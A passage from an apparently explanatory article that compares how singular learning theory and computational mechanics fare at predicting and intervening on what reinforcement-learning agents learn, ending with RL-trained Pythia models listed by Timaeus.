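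| Intervention that changes the outcome | Met in the grid world | Met for a predictor's outputs, not for an RL agent |

SLT is ahead on intervention in RL, since removing certain starting positions changed which policy the agents learned. But the researchers chose those positions after examining susceptibilities from earlier runs, and the intervention made the agents worse. They also tried patterning on the starting positions, but the results were not clear enough to pursue. Scaling up will be difficult because each measurement requires an estimate of regret, and the researchers expect language models to need a substitute that takes less computation.

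Computational mechanics has the better record of advance predictions, but nearly all of them are about networks that learn to predict. Its closest result in RL comes from small Q-learning networks. That result supports a general expectation about what agents store, but nothing as detailed as the geometry Simplex calculated for prediction networks.

SLT researchers may be closest to meeting the requirement for a pretrained language model. By July 2026, Timaeus had put RL-trained versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models, on its Hugging Face page. Judging by their names, the models have 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and one was trained using GRPO with a reward for negative sentiment. The listing gives no results, and no published paper seems to describe the models yet.
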